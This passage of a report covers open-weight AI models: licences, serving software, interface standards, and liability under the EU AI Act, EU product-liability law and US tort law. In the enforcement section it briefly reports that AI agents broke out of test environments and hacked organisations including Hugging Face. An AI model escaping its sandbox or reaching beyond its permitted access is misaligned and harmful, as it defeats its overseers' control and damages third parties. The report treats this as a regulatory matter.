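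Developers can reply that people chose the data, the architecture and the training settings. They can also compare weights to a compiled program, which copyright protects even though a compiler automatically produced its machine instructions from a programmer's code. The comparison is imperfect because the programmer wrote the code that the compiler translates, whereas most of the text used to train a language model belongs to other people. European law separately protects databases that took substantial investment to assemble, but it defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, which hardly describes weights.

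If copyright doesn't apply, the original developer can still argue that the user accepted a contract. The difference matters most for people who get the model from someone else. Suppose Anna downloads Gemma, accepts Google's terms, fine-tunes the model and uploads it with an Apache tag. Ben downloads Anna's version and never sees Google's agreement. If the weights are under copyright, Anna couldn't give Ben rights that she didn't have, and Google could act against both of them. If they aren't, Google may have a claim against Anna for breach of contract, but Ben never agreed to Google's terms. Anyone who downloads a model with one of the changed licence tags that Laufer and colleagues counted could be in Ben's position.

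The original developers have had more success getting platforms to act than stopping individual users. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a tool for downloading its first Llama model, whose weights had leaked. GitHub removed the tool, although no court had decided whether Meta owned a copyright in the weights. People kept sharing the weights elsewhere.

A platform's caution can also hurt the original developer. In June 2024 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, temporarily banned everything based on Stable Diffusion 3 because it feared that the licence gave Stability AI too much power over fine-tuned models. Stability AI hadn't tried to enforce the licence, and it loosened the terms the following month.

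## Serving software, release timing and shared standards

A permissive licence doesn't help someone who has no program that can run the model. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, the serving programs vLLM and SGLang could run them the same day because their developers had already worked with Moonshot. People who wanted to use llama.cpp had to repair the model's text format themselves. So an originator depends on other developers' software to reach its users, but it can influence those developers through early access and release timing.

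### Adding a model to the software

A file of weights doesn't contain the calculations that turn a prompt into an answer, so each serving program needs its own code for the model's architecture. Some originators add that code to Transformers, Hugging Face's library, and others ship it with the weights. Kimi K3 came with Moonshot's own Python code, which Transformers runs only if the user agrees to trust it.

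The contributors' guide for llama.cpp sets out three steps for adding a new model architecture. A contributor first extends the script that converts models to the GGUF format, then lists the architecture's tables of weights in the program's source code, and then writes out the calculations in order. The contributor should also check that the model works on ordinary processors, NVIDIA chips and Apple chips before asking the maintainers to accept the code. If a chip's software lacks an operation that the model needs, someone has to write that too.

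The conversion script reads the architecture's name from the model's configuration file and looks it up in a list, according to Hugging Face's *llama.cpp*. A fine-tune of Qwen normally keeps the name of its parent's architecture, so it needs no new code. An originator can also avoid new code by reusing an old design, but programmers have to add support for a new one.

### Who runs the projects

Hugging Face maintains Transformers and gained considerable influence over llama.cpp in February 2026, when ggml.ai, the company of llama.cpp's creator, Georgi Gerganov, joined Hugging Face. The announcement, which Willison quotes, calls Transformers the "source of truth" for model definitions and promises to make moving models from Transformers to llama.cpp nearly automatic.

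vLLM belongs to the PyTorch Foundation, a non-profit that also hosts five other projects, according to PyTorch Foundation's *Driving the Future of Open Source AI*. Twelve project leads plan the work, and five lead maintainers decide when the leads can't agree. vLLM's *Governance Process* states that "no one buys their way into governance", and gives the right to approve code to individuals, not companies. Model developers and chip makers advise the leads through a shared Slack channel.

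Companies still have influence through the people they employ. Three of the five lead maintainers helped found Inferact, a start-up that *Inferact Launched* (Mo, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes as an effort to make vLLM the world's standard software for running models. But no single company writes all the code. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* credits 270 contributors with 584 changes, including a large effort to make Kimi K3 faster.

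### What Moonshot supplied, and what others repaired

Most of K3's layers keep a running summary of the text instead of a record of every token. This makes very long conversations practical, but it interferes with the common practice of storing the work done on the opening of a prompt and reusing it when another request begins the same way. To reuse that work with K3, the serving program needs the summary as it stood where the two prompts diverge, and saving a summary after every token would take far too much memory.

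vLLM (2026) describes how its developers and Moonshot's redesigned the program's storage to solve this. The new design also works for other models that mix the two kinds of layer, so Moonshot's choice of architecture changed software that its competitors use.

vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) and the earlier preview show how the participants divided the work:

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
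| Moonshot | Details of the architecture before release, the first version of the model code, and fast code for the new layers |
| Inferact | Most of the integration with vLLM, and a small draft model that roughly tripled the speed for a single user |
| NVIDIA and AMD | Code tuned to their own chips |
| Shikhar Mishra, an independent programmer | A faster version of Moonshot's code for an older NVIDIA chip |

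SGLang's developers did similar work with Moonshot and NVIDIA. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model's design conflicted with most of their software's assumptions in at least one place.

Before 27 July, Moonshot directly controlled who could run K3 outside the company. A few partners tested it early, and each needed approval from both Moonshot and the vLLM team. vLLM's developers had also asked Moonshot to announce the model first and publish the weights later, so that they could work with final files instead of a moving deadline, and Moonshot agreed.

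Moonshot formats conversations with a Python program, which llama.cpp can't use, and did not supply a chat template in the usual format. Within hours of the release, Unsloth, a company that repackages models, uploaded a substitute, but its output differed from Moonshot's whenever a conversation included tools. A volunteer then wrote a more exact version, checked it against Moonshot's program on 24,000 randomly generated conversations, and submitted it to Moonshot's Hugging Face repository. A second volunteer found that this version failed in llama.cpp because one of its variables was called "items", a name llama.cpp already used for something else. They renamed the variable, and the second volunteer put the corrected template into his own GGUF files without waiting for Moonshot.

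Outsiders had also helped fix an earlier Kimi model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recounts how a user traced Kimi K2's failed tool calls to a setting that vLLM was discarding for security reasons. Without that setting, the prompt lacked the token that marks the start of the model's reply. Moonshot corrected the settings file on Hugging Face. Gerganov wrote in March 2026 that people running local models are very probably seeing something "broken in some subtle way", because different parties develop the components in the chain.

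Moonshot can check hosting companies' work with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests for common faults. Baseten, one of those companies, recommends it. The verifier resembles Sun's compatibility test for Java, except that it checks whether a host runs the model accurately, not whether a derivative behaves as Moonshot wants.

### How quickly people move to a new version

The time between a model's release and a derivative depends mostly on how much training the derivative needs.

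| Original model | Derivative | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Unsloth's repackaged copy | Hours |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Perplexity's R1 1776 | Four weeks |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Cursor's Composer 2 | Seven weeks |
| Qwen2.5, September 2024 | rinna's Japanese models | Five months |

These are well-known cases, and slower developers attract less notice. These cases also show how soon someone can adopt a new model, not how soon most people do.

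New releases get attention quickly. Qwen3.8-27B received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise the site had recorded, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 4 September 2026, and Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads within the model's first month.

But derivatives appear more steadily than this suggests. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's finding that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of 2026, and that individual launches don't explain all of the growth. The total was then 151,448 and had passed 170,000 by the autumn report, so the pace probably hadn't changed much. The counts group all versions of Qwen together, so they don't show how many people were still building on old ones.

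Downloads show much more clearly how long old models stay in use. No model released in 2026 was among the site's 25 most downloaded by August, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). theCUBE Research reports that only one model was in the top 25 for both downloads and likes that year. It cites all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model from 2021 that turns sentences into numbers for search, as one example of lasting use. Automated downloads inflate these figures, but they also mean that some products still depend on the old models.

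### Why a new model can't repair an old one

Suppose a bank fine-tunes Qwen3.8-27B to sort customers' complaints, and the model mishandles those written in Welsh. If Alibaba fixes the fault in its next model, the bank's copy will stay the same because nothing connects it to Alibaba. The bank could download the new model, but that would be a general chatbot without the bank's fine-tuning.

An adapter doesn't avoid the problem, because the bank trained it to correct the old model's weights. If the new tables have a different shape, the adapter won't load. The bank would have to retrain, and it may reasonably decide that a few Welsh complaints don't justify the work.

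A successor model can therefore attract people who are choosing a model or already planning to retrain, but others will switch only if they have a reason to.

### Withholding the next model

Meta has changed its mind several times about publishing its models. The table combines RedMonk's account with later news.

| Model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 and Llama 3 | Published on the day of the announcement |
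| Llama 3.1 | Published after 96 days |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Never published |
| Muse Spark | Kept closed at its launch in spring 2026 |
| Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model | Announced in August 2026 under an Apache licence |
| Muse Spark Open | Published on 14 October 2026 |

People still had to wait for the weights after Meta's August announcement. *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) and *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) both reported it as a release, but RedMonk found that Meta had only promised the weights "soon" and had announced a newer version before delivering them. The larger model came two months later, and *Welcome Muse Spark Open* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported that anyone could download and fine-tune it.

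A company that had built on Llama could keep using it throughout, but in the spring it couldn't know whether Meta would publish a successor. It could wait, stay on an ageing model or move to another family. By the summer Qwen had 4.7 times as many derivatives as Llama. Meta's retreat can't fully explain that lead, since Qwen was overtaking Llama before Muse Spark appeared. *The ATOM Report* (2026) also found evidence that American models stay relatively popular long after release, so withholding a successor doesn't quickly end the use of an old model.

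The effect is clearer among very large models. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest original American open-weight model had fewer than 130 billion parameters, while Chinese developers released at least one model with more than 750 billion every month. Most American releases above 100 billion parameters were versions of Chinese models, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Many of these only converted the original to run on particular chips. Still, American companies that wanted to adapt a large model often took a Chinese one because few American developers had published any.

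Chinese developers also withhold models. In 2025 Alibaba kept its largest models, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, on its own service and published smaller ones. ByteDance kept its main Doubao models closed while releasing a 36-billion-parameter model called Seed-OSS. Alibaba doesn't seem to have lost much influence over derivatives by doing this, probably because it kept publishing the sizes that people build on.

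Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that China's government has the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights but has so far judged the risks acceptable. He thinks the companies benefit from releasing their models because it attracts investors and staff, and because a chip shortage makes it hard for them to serve every user themselves.

### How OpenAI's interface became the usual one

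OpenAI introduced its chat interface in March 2023. Each request names a model and lists the messages so far with their roles. Many applications soon used this format, so developers of serving software made their software accept it too. A company could then switch from OpenAI's model to one on its own computer by changing the address and the model's name. The instructions for running Moonshot AI's K3 on vLLM, for example, use OpenAI's client library, with "EMPTY" in place of the customer's key.

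Conventions for tool calls spread the same way. In June 2023 OpenAI gave developers a structured format for describing functions to a model and receiving its calls. Models write these calls in different formats internally, so the serving software needs a separate translator for each one.

OpenAI can change its interface at any time without a committee's approval, and others decide whether to follow. Anthropic has a rival format, which many hosting companies also support.

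Other originators face pressure to follow OpenAI's choices. OpenAI sends a tool's inputs as a single string of text, but K3's format needs them separated, which a standard template can't do. OpenAI also now prefers to label an application's instructions "developer" instead of "system". The volunteer who wrote K3's template found that Moonshot's program silently drops any message with that label.

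The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, standardises another connection, between AI applications and the tools and data sources they use. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 so that developers wouldn't have to write separate code for every pairing. A company might run an MCP server for its calendar. The server gives the application a list of actions, such as "create event", with a description of each and the inputs it needs. The application passes the list to the model, the model chooses an action, and the application sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

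OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and other large developers followed. That December, Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The protocol's existing maintainers continued to decide technical questions. Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher, calls the move "at least a partial guarantee of its independence".

### Do standards steer behaviour?

MCP specifies how an application requests a new calendar event. It doesn't determine whether the model should create one without asking or what it should write in the invitation, so two models can use the same server correctly and behave very differently.

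Standards can still change behaviour indirectly. Suppose a shop tells its assistant, in a "developer" message, never to promise a refund of more than $50. If the shop switches to K3 and its serving software passes the message on unchanged, Moonshot's program drops the rule without reporting an error. The assistant may then promise a customer $500, although nobody changed K3's weights or decided to make the assistant more generous. The model also reads the tool descriptions that an MCP server supplies, so whoever writes them can influence which tool it picks.

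The original developer rarely controls these effects. A shared interface mostly weakens its position, because customers who can switch providers by changing the address their software connects to have less reason to accept terms they dislike.

### Hosts, chip makers and Hugging Face

Companies that host a model as large as K3 have much more direct control over its behavior than Moonshot does. vLLM's developers recommend running K3 on eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors, and it needs at least 16 of the previous generation. Most people will therefore use a host, which can choose the version, add instructions, filter answers and close a customer's account. Hosts have no such control over someone running a 27-billion-parameter model at home. DigitalOcean offered K3 on the day Moonshot published it, according to *Under the Hood* (Dieu and Murthy, 2026).

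| Party | Can it stop a particular use? | What it can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Originator | On its own service, or possibly through a contract or licence | Architecture, original defaults, and when the next model appears |
| Cloud host | Yes, for its own customers | Version, price, filters and added instructions |
| Hugging Face | It can remove files from its site, but not from users' computers | What people find, and how easily Transformers and llama.cpp run it |
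| Chip maker | Rarely, once it has sold the chip | Which models run fast on its hardware |

NVIDIA and AMD also publish models. Each added more than 200 repositories to Hugging Face in the first seven months of 2026, and no other American company added as many. Many of these repositories contained models adapted to the company's own chips. Both companies benefit when people run any model on their hardware, so they have little reason to care how a derivative answers questions. Their choices affect which models people can afford to use.

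### If models are easy to replace

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Krikorian (2026) argues that models are becoming interchangeable and that power is moving to the software around them. He is the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology. In his example, one developer turns a model into a scam-call operation and another turns the same model into a nurse-advice line. The surrounding software determines what the model can access, remember and do. He advises developers to keep a second model ready so that they can stop using the first.

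If he is right, an originator that withholds its next model or ships unwelcome defaults will lose users. There is good evidence that users can move quickly. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese open-weight models rose from 4.5% of business use on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63% by the summer of 2026. Even companies that do their own training can switch. For example, rinna built Japanese models on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 between its two series based on Qwen.

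Switching models takes more work for some users than for others. An application that sends ordinary questions to a hosted model may need only a new address and some testing. A company with a fine-tuned model must train again, and may find that the replacement handles its tools or its customers' language less well. Models also still differ in ways that matter to developers. O'Reilly quotes the developer Drew Breunig, who prefers GLM and Kimi because they follow directions better in his software.

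Being able to switch models also protects users only while other companies keep publishing weights. A developer who dislikes Alibaba's terms can move to Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai, but all four are Chinese companies. If the Chinese government told them to stop releasing weights, their users would lose most of the strongest alternatives at once. Existing copies would keep working, and Meta, NVIDIA and a few others might fill some of the gap, though developers have little reason to count on Meta, given its record.

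## What the law says about the maker of the original model

The original maker may have legal duties for a model it can no longer control. In the European Union, some duties depend on how much computing power went into the model, others on whether the maker supplied it as part of its business, and a few on whether the maker still controls it. American courts would mostly have to apply older doctrines about machines and their parts. Competition law, which limited Google's contracts with phone makers, is a separate matter.

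### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters typically takes about that many operations. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

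The provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name in the course of a commercial activity. This applies even if they offer the model for free or are based outside the EU. When Alibaba uploads a Qwen model to Hugging Face, Alibaba is the provider. The original maker can avoid this role by clearly ruling out distribution and use of the model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the provider.

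Open-source release removes some duties, but not for models with systemic risk, meaning those advanced enough to cause harm on a large scale.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
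| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Commission justifies the exemption partly on the grounds that open release brings transparency. Published weights reveal little about the training data, so the two duties concerning that data remain. Transparency also does little by itself to prevent large-scale harm, which helps explain why systemic-risk models lose the exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest this by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but not by citing its safeguards.

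A model qualifies as open source only if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. The Apache licence qualifies. Llama 3.3's licence does not, because the Commission rules out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users. Kimi K3's requirement that large hosts sign a separate agreement would probably fail too. Kimi K2's naming rule is harder to classify, because a licence may require credit, but this one requires it only from large companies. Alibaba can sell hosting for an open model and keep the exemption, as long as people can also use the model without paying.

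### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the Commission decided that the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

Suppose training the original model took 3×10²⁴ operations. By a common approximation, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so this could be a 27-billion-parameter model trained on about 18.5 trillion tokens. The threshold would then be 10²⁴ operations, or about 6.2 trillion tokens of further training. A fine-tune on 620 million tokens takes about 10²⁰ operations, which is one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

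Original developers often don't publish their training compute. If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate the figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the general-purpose threshold, about 3.3×10²² operations, or a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk. The same fine-tune is still about 330 times too small to reach the lower figure.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the threshold. Cursor's Composer 2 may be one that does. If Kimi K2.5 accounted for only a quarter of Composer 2's total compute, as a Cursor executive said, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then have a provider's duties in Europe, but it would only have to document its own changes.

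The fine-tuner who used 10²⁰ operations has no duties as a model provider. The originator keeps its duties for the original model but doesn't have to document somebody else's fine-tune. If the fine-tuner builds the model into a product, such as a tool for screening job applicants, it becomes the provider of an AI system and must follow any rules for that kind of system. If it only uploads the weights, the Act may not give anyone a duty that specifically covers the change.

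Systemic-risk models may be an exception. The Commission says the original maker can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the risk. This implies that the maker should be able to foresee the effects of smaller modifications, so its risk assessment of the original model probably has to consider that people will fine-tune away the refusals.

Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour changes, as Naseh and colleagues' experiment with 30 censored answers about Taiwan showed. The Commission's underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission calls its one-third compute threshold "indicative", so it could in principle treat a small but dangerous fine-tune differently.

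### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models, require them to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As of early December it had not announced a fine or a formal investigation under these powers. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January.

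Those inquiries concern AI agents that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, not open weights or derivatives. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing.

Many older open models don't have to comply yet, because providers have until 2 August 2027 for any model they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. These models include DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 and Kimi K2. A recall would also work badly for open weights, since it couldn't reach copies people had already downloaded.

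### Liability for defective products

A fine goes to the public budget and doesn't compensate people a model has injured. They may have a claim under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026.

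A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, or the loss of data they don't use for work. A job applicant rejected by a biased model would have to claim under a different law.

It isn't certain that a file of weights is a product. The directive covers software but not information. Weights do nothing until a serving program loads them, but they determine almost everything the running program writes. A court could also treat them as a component, a category that includes any intangible item integrated into a product.

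### Is a free download commercial?

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository counts as putting it on the market only if the uploader does so commercially. A volunteer like bartowski, who offers quantized models free of charge, probably isn't liable under the directive.

Alibaba has a weaker case. A court would have good reasons to treat its release of Qwen3.8-27B as commercial, although none has yet had to decide. Under the directive, a company can supply something free of charge and still be acting commercially, for example in a promotional campaign. Alibaba sells hosting for its models, and the free weights help attract customers. The directive also describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared, and Alibaba does not share its training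 code and data. In its defence, Alibaba could argue that it charges nothing for the model and asks for no personal data in return.

When a company builds non-commercial open-source software into a product, only the company is liable for defects in that software. An academic group that publishes a model for research could therefore be safe from claims under the directive even if a business later sells a product based on it.

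### Who made the dosing assistant?

Suppose a Dutch company takes an open-weight model from a commercial developer, fine-tunes it on medical notes, and sells the result as a dosing assistant. The assistant recommends ten times the right dose, and a patient is injured.

The company is the manufacturer of the assistant, so the patient can claim against it even if the error came from the original weights. If those weights were defective, the patient can also claim against the originator as the manufacturer of a component. Either may have to pay the full amount and then seek a contribution from the other. The originator can't avoid the patient's claim with a disclaimer in its licence.

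The originator has two useful defences. It can show that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the model, or that the problem lies in the design of the assistant. The second defence might often succeed, because a general chat model that occasionally gets a dose wrong may be safe enough for general use but unsuitable for a hospital.

The company might instead sell the fine-tuned model as a modified version of the original. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. This rule has no compute threshold, so a fine-tuner whose compute is 10,000 times below the AI Act's threshold may still be liable for damage. The fine-tuner can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product that its modification didn't affect. This may be easier to prove with an adapter,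 which leaves the original weights unchanged, than after full fine-tuning.

Read literally, the directive might not treat someone who fine-tunes away a model's refusals as a manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial only if it creates or increases a hazard and the original manufacturer did not foresee it in its initial risk assessment. Removing refusals certainly increases a hazard, but thousands of people have done it, so a careful originator would include it in its risk assessment. Courts may still treat the fine-tuner as a manufacturer by relying on the directive's preamble, which describes a change in the product's risk as enough.

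### Control without installation

The maker of the original model can normally defend itself by showing that a defect arose after release. It loses this defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. It counts as having control if it can supply updates, or if it authorises or consents to what someone else does to the product.

Google plainly has such control over Play Services. Alibaba can publish corrected weights for Qwen3.8-27B but can't install them. The directive refers only to the ability to "supply" updates. Under its preamble, a manufacturer isn't liable for a missing security update if supplying or installing it was beyond its control, for example because the product's owner didn't install it.

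On the most natural reading, Alibaba keeps control of its own unmodified model in this legal sense, even though it can't change anybody's copy. If someone discovered a dangerous flaw that Alibaba could fix, publishing the fix would be safer than doing nothing. Alibaba would then not be responsible for people who kept the old file.

A narrower reading is possible because the preamble refers to a manufacturer that "retains" the ability to supply updates, which may mean a lasting connection to the product, such as automatic updates. The broad reading would leave most software companies in control until the usual ten-year limit on claims expired, since almost any of them can post a new file on a website.

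Neither reading gives Alibaba much control over derivatives. A new Qwen model wouldn't repair the Dutch company's dosing assistant, and under the directive a better product doesn't by itself make an earlier one defective. But if the error is in the chat template, Alibaba could publish a correction that many derivatives could use unchanged.

Consent is the harder part of the definition to apply. The Apache licence expressly permits people to modify a model. If that counts as authorising each modification, every fine-tune is within the original maker's control, and the original maker may be liable for defects that strangers introduce. The fine-tuner would then not count as a manufacturer merely for modifying the model.

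Lawmakers can hardly have intended this. They wrote that a manufacturer doesn't consent to somebody adding a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. An open licence goes further because it permits changes, but a court could still require the manufacturer to have approved the particular change. A commercial contract may provide that approval. Moonshot's authorised partnership with Cursor looks more like consent than its public licence does, so an originator that works closely with a customer could take on more liability than one that publishes its weights and has no contact with users.

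### How far countries have got

Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, found in about August that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Austria consulted on a draft until 12 November but had no bill before parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*.

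Until a country passes a law to implement the directive, injured people there generally can't use the directive itself against a private company. The Commission can begin proceedings against governments that miss the deadline. It did so over other directives in September and gave the countries two months to reply, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026).

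National laws also differ on whether a manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Most countries that have published drafts or laws allow this defence. Finland's draft omits it, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*. An originator whose model passed on a hidden trait that no known test could detect might therefore have a defence in Germany but not in Finland.

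The new rules cover only products that manufacturers first put on the market after 8 December 2026. A dosing assistant that goes on sale in 2027 would fall under them, but Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B before that date, in August 2026. A court might have to decide whether a copy downloaded in 2027 counts as an old product or a new one.

The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on a company's fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided in October over whether to revive such rules. For now, claims based on fault depend on each country's law.

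### Negligence in the United States

No U.S. federal statute specifically settles who is liable for harm caused by a derived model. An injured person would mostly rely on state tort law, which courts use to make people pay for harm they cause. To prove negligence, the person must show that the original model's maker owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to take reasonable care.

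Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose an originator could remove dangerous documents from its training data for $1 million, and this would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would save $5 million on average, so leaving it out would be careless.

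Now suppose the maker could spend the same $1 million on refusal training, but most criminals would remove the refusals. If this training cut the chance of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save $500,000 on average and wouldn't be worth its cost. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but experiments on how well safeguards survive fine-tuning would be useful evidence.

Losing control of the copies doesn't excuse a careless release, because a court looks at what the originator should have done before releasing the model. The loss of control matters more for the originator's duties after release. Many states require a seller to warn customers about a danger it discovers later, but usually only if it can identify them and they can act on the warning. An originator can post a notice on Hugging Face, but it doesn't know who has the weights.

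The originator can also argue that the person who fine-tuned the model caused the harm. Courts often accept this argument when that person deliberately committed a crime, but they are less likely to accept it if the release was careless because of the risk of such a crime.

### Parts and altered machines

American product liability, like the European directive, can apply without proof of carelessness. It covers businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products commercially, and giving away a free promotional sample can count. Under a 1998 rule from the American Law Institute, an influential group of legal scholars and judges, a component's supplier is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. An originator that only publishes weights hasn't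 participated in integrating them into a product, but one that sends engineers to help a customer adapt them may have.

A Florida case shows how the rule could reach a model developer, although the case didn't involve open weights. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her to treat the app as a product for claims about its design. The judge also allowed her claim against Google as a component manufacturer, because she alleged that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

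Manufacturers have another defence if somebody altered the product. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the machine's manufacturer was not liable because it had no duty to design a product whose safety features nobody could circumvent. The maker of the original model could make the same argument if a fine-tuner removed the model's refusals.

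The defence has limits. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), the same court considered a meat grinder whose owner had removed the safety guard. It held that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the danger of such a change, even if it isn't liable for the design. In other states, the defence depends on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. An originator could hardly deny foreseeing that people would remove refusals, though it could argue that those people don't need a warning.

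### Cases involving open models

No US court appears to have decided whether a developer that releases a model's weights is liable for harm caused by someone else's fine-tuned version. In a related case, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites in August 2024 for using AI to create fake nude images. Some services of this kind use altered versions of open image models, but the city did not sue the developers of the original models.

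In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued the maker of an original model directly. A federal judge has let them pursue a claim that Stability AI encouraged copyright infringement by distributing Stable Diffusion, its open image model. The artists argue that the model contains their work in some form, so the alleged wrong is in what Stability AI released, not in what a fine-tuner added. A victory for them would therefore do little to clarify liability for derivatives.

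### Bills that would change the rules

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, addressed derivatives directly. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The compute threshold for fine-tuning was 30% of the minimum for an original model, which is close to the Commission's threshold.

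SB 1047 treated smaller fine-tunes very differently from the EU guidelines. It still counted them as derivatives of the original model, and it required the original developer to take reasonable care that they didn't create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down, but amendments limited this requirement to copies and derivatives under its control. Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models without considering whether people used them in risky settings.

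*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the newsletter Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which matters for open weights because a regulator can't stop every copy after release.

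The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, has the most direct liability rule. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent built on open weights hacked a hospital without anyone asking it to, the hospital might have a claim against the developer. That would depend on whether a model still counts as the developer's own after someone else fine-tunes it. A scam that a fine-tuner deliberately trained a model to run would be harder to call unintended. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again in the next one.

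### What each rule turns on

| Rule | Mainly turns on | Does losing control of the copies help the originator? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for original models | Size and commercial supply | No |
| AI Act threshold for modifiers | Size of the further training | No |
| Product Liability Directive's open-source exclusion | Commercial activity | No |
| Product Liability Directive on defects that arise after release | Control | Yes |
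| US negligence | Reasonable care | Not if the release itself was careless |
| US component rule | A defect in the part, or participation in the product | Only if the part wasn't defective |
| US rule on altered products | The alteration and, in some states, whether it was foreseeable | Indirectly |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Size and cost | Only for the shutdown duty |
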